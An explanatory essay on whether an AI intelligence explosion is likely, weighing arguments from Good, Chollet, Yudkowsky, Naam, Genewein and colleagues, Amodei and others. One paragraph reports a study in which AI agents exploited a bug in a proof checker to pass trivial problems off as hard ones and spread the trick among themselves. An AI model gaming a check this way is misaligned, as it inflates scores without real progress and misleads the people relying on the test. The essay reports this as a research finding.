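The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion, and that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

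The word "unquestionably" goes too far, because each new machine might be a smaller improvement than the last. If successive improvements are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, their total never exceeds 1. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, makes a similar objection using chess, where extra computing power brings diminishing returns. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000 makes further progress only 10 percent faster, so growth is only slightly faster than linear. The post calls it very plausible that designing machines has similar diminishing returns, but says we can't know for sure.

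Chollet went further in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence works only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture, so nobody can make a brain in a jar arbitrarily intelligent. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human contact never fully acquire language. He also argued that all intelligence is specialised, citing the no-free-lunch theorem. He added that science already improves its own tools, yet its progress has been roughly steady while the resources spent on it have grown enormously.

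Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk. He agreed that intelligence depends on its situation, but argued that some minds cope with far more situations than others. Unlike octopuses, for example, people can walk on the Moon. As for the octopus's body, he expected that people could learn to control an octopus-like robot from a console, just as they learn to fly planes.

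His main example compares ways of predicting a coin that may be biased. One predictor always gives heads a probability of 0.73, which is ideal if that happens to be right and poor otherwise. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

The predictor's probability for heads starts at one half and is about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. It can learn any fixed bias, but if the results repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, it learns only that heads comes up a third of the time. A person soon notices the pattern and predicts every toss. Solomonoff induction would learn to predict any pattern that a short program can produce. So in a world with patterns, some predictors are more general than others.

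Yudkowsky also responded to the point about upbringing. Human children have nearly always grown up among people, so their genes didn't need to store what other people would teach them. The absence of that knowledge from our genes doesn't show that an engineer couldn't build it in. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that started with no human games and, after three days of playing against itself, was far better than the best human players, who had drawn on centuries of shared experience.

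AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a machine can sometimes replace what a culture has accumulated. But it had the exact rules of Go, so it could generate as much experience as it needed in simulation. Nobody can write down equally exact rules for a living cell or a national economy. Chollet was right that a mind's surroundings limit what it can learn, but this doesn't make an intelligence explosion impossible. Whether one happens depends on how much each round of improvement contributes to the next.

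### How strong is the loop now?

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates from the best current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In a simple model, a self-sustaining loop turns every gain into another gain of the same size. A loop a fifth as strong follows a gain of 1 with further gains of 0.2, 0.04 and so on, for a total of 1.25. For a loop a tenth as strong, the total is 1.11. AI would speed up its own development a little, but most of the progress would still have to come from more chips, money and people.

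Naam argues that ideas get harder to find, that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, and that there is no sign of runaway progress. He expects AI to improve very fast compared with almost any other technology. He also notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

Ord's analysis suggests a reason not to rely too heavily on such an estimate, which is that whether growth explodes depends on f(A) at every level, including levels nobody has reached. No measurement over a limited range can therefore confirm an explosion or rule one out. Weak returns today are some evidence against an explosion, but the loop might become stronger when AI takes over the last steps people still do. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, the limit on research capacity rises steeply as the share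 of tasks only people can do shrinks.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that automation will get that far without trouble. He expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would remain a bottleneck because they would still do the essential work between tasks, which is hard to formalise. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) is more optimistic about the speed of progress. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he expects superintelligence by 2030, although he has long argued that models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn.

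Running more copies of an AI system might make up for slow progress in each copy. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people is slow and expensive, but AI systems could also do the research. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, the number of AI systems doing research could grow 18-fold in about 15 months.

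This assumes that 18 copies are worth 18 researchers. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, finds that adding agents increases speed a lot, because they can work on many problems at once, but increases intelligence much less. On harder problems, he says, the gains often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He admits there is less experimental data than he would like. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how much a group of nearly identical models can outperform its members. They also point out that even digital researchers have to run experiments and wait for the results.

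They list seven possible bottlenecks on the way to superintelligence and suggest a way around each. Some match Ord's ceilings, such as a shortage of good text, which might matter less if models can learn from simulations and from their own attempts at tasks. Others are of a different kind. Governments might deliberately slow AI down after an accident, and AI trained on human concepts might be unable to form new ones. For example, they think a model trained only on science from before Newton would be very unlikely to work out general relativity.

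One of the seven bottlenecks that Genewein and colleagues discuss is the lack of good tests for abilities beyond our own. In a study they describe, AI agents were proving mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference when one found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let agents swap a hard problem for a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, though some agents tried to report it. A self-improvement loop that relies on such a test could keep raising its score without becoming more capable. Genewein and colleagues don't predict which of the bottlenecks, if any, would stop progress and which would only slow it down.

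### Room above human level

Chess endings with up to seven pieces are among the few tasks where we can compare people and machines with the actual limit, because a computer can play them perfectly from a database. Some of the wins take more than 500 moves against the best defence, and no person could find them unaided. Human play therefore falls well short of the limit, while machines have reached it. A superintelligence could not get a better result against perfect defence than an old laptop with the database.

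Machines are also far ahead of people in the full game, but nobody knows how far the machines are from perfect play. Genewein and colleagues expect that even superintelligence won't be able to play provably perfect chess, but add that this may hardly matter, because good approximations play very well with far less computation.

The most striking evidence from 2026 comes from mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to early December, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. The solved problems include the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November using the company's Claude models. Many of these problems had defeated very capable mathematicians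 for decades, so humans were not near the limit of what could be proved.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's October results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems given to a model. The model fully solved 63 percent of the 372, or about 6 percent of all the problems it tried, and solved special cases of another 27 percent. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech et al. very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, so most were general proofs. The results don't show how much room for progress remains, because a longer attempt or a better model might solve the other problems, and mathematicians can always pose harder ones.

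Success in mathematics is weak evidence about other fields, because a mathematician needs no laboratory and a computer can check a fully formal proof. Ord notes that much recent AI progress has relied on training on tasks whose results a computer can verify, and he thinks performance may level off where no such check exists. Current models have failed to design useful AI evaluations for METR, which fits this view. Even a large advance in mathematics may take time to matter elsewhere. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's October results, though he has no doubt that some would follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas.

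In other tasks, the outside world limits progress. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) borrows an idea from economics to describe this. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and if it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't help much. Amodei proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, meaning how much extra intelligence would help with a task if everything else stayed the same. Besides intelligence, the limiting factors may be the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, unpredictability, and what people and the laws of physics allow.

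Particle physics is his example of missing data. Physicists have many ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that they would do drastically better if they were superintelligent, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. In biology the main problem is often time. Growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months, and studies of people often take years.

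Suppose a project takes ten years, five spent thinking and five spent waiting for experiments that have to be done one after another. If the thinking becomes a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over five years. But if better thinking also halves the number of experiments, it takes about two and a half. Most further time savings would therefore come from choosing better experiments or inventing methods that make some unnecessary.

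Amodei thinks this room is large. He estimates that major discoveries, often new tools or techniques, come about once a year and account for more than half of all progress in biology, and that with many more talented researchers they could come at least ten times as often. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He thinks that for much of that time they lacked the idea. This is a good argument for high returns to intelligence, but his list of discoveries is a biased sample, since it leaves out ideas that failed because nobody could test them.

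The first limit is therefore likely to differ between fields, and in most of them it will probably not be a limit on intelligence itself. Where a computer can check the results, as in mathematics, AI will probably run short of computing power or better algorithms first. Where the results depend on patients or particle accelerators, it may run short of data and time even though hardware could still improve a lot. A more intelligent system might need fewer clinical trials, but it could not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for ten years.
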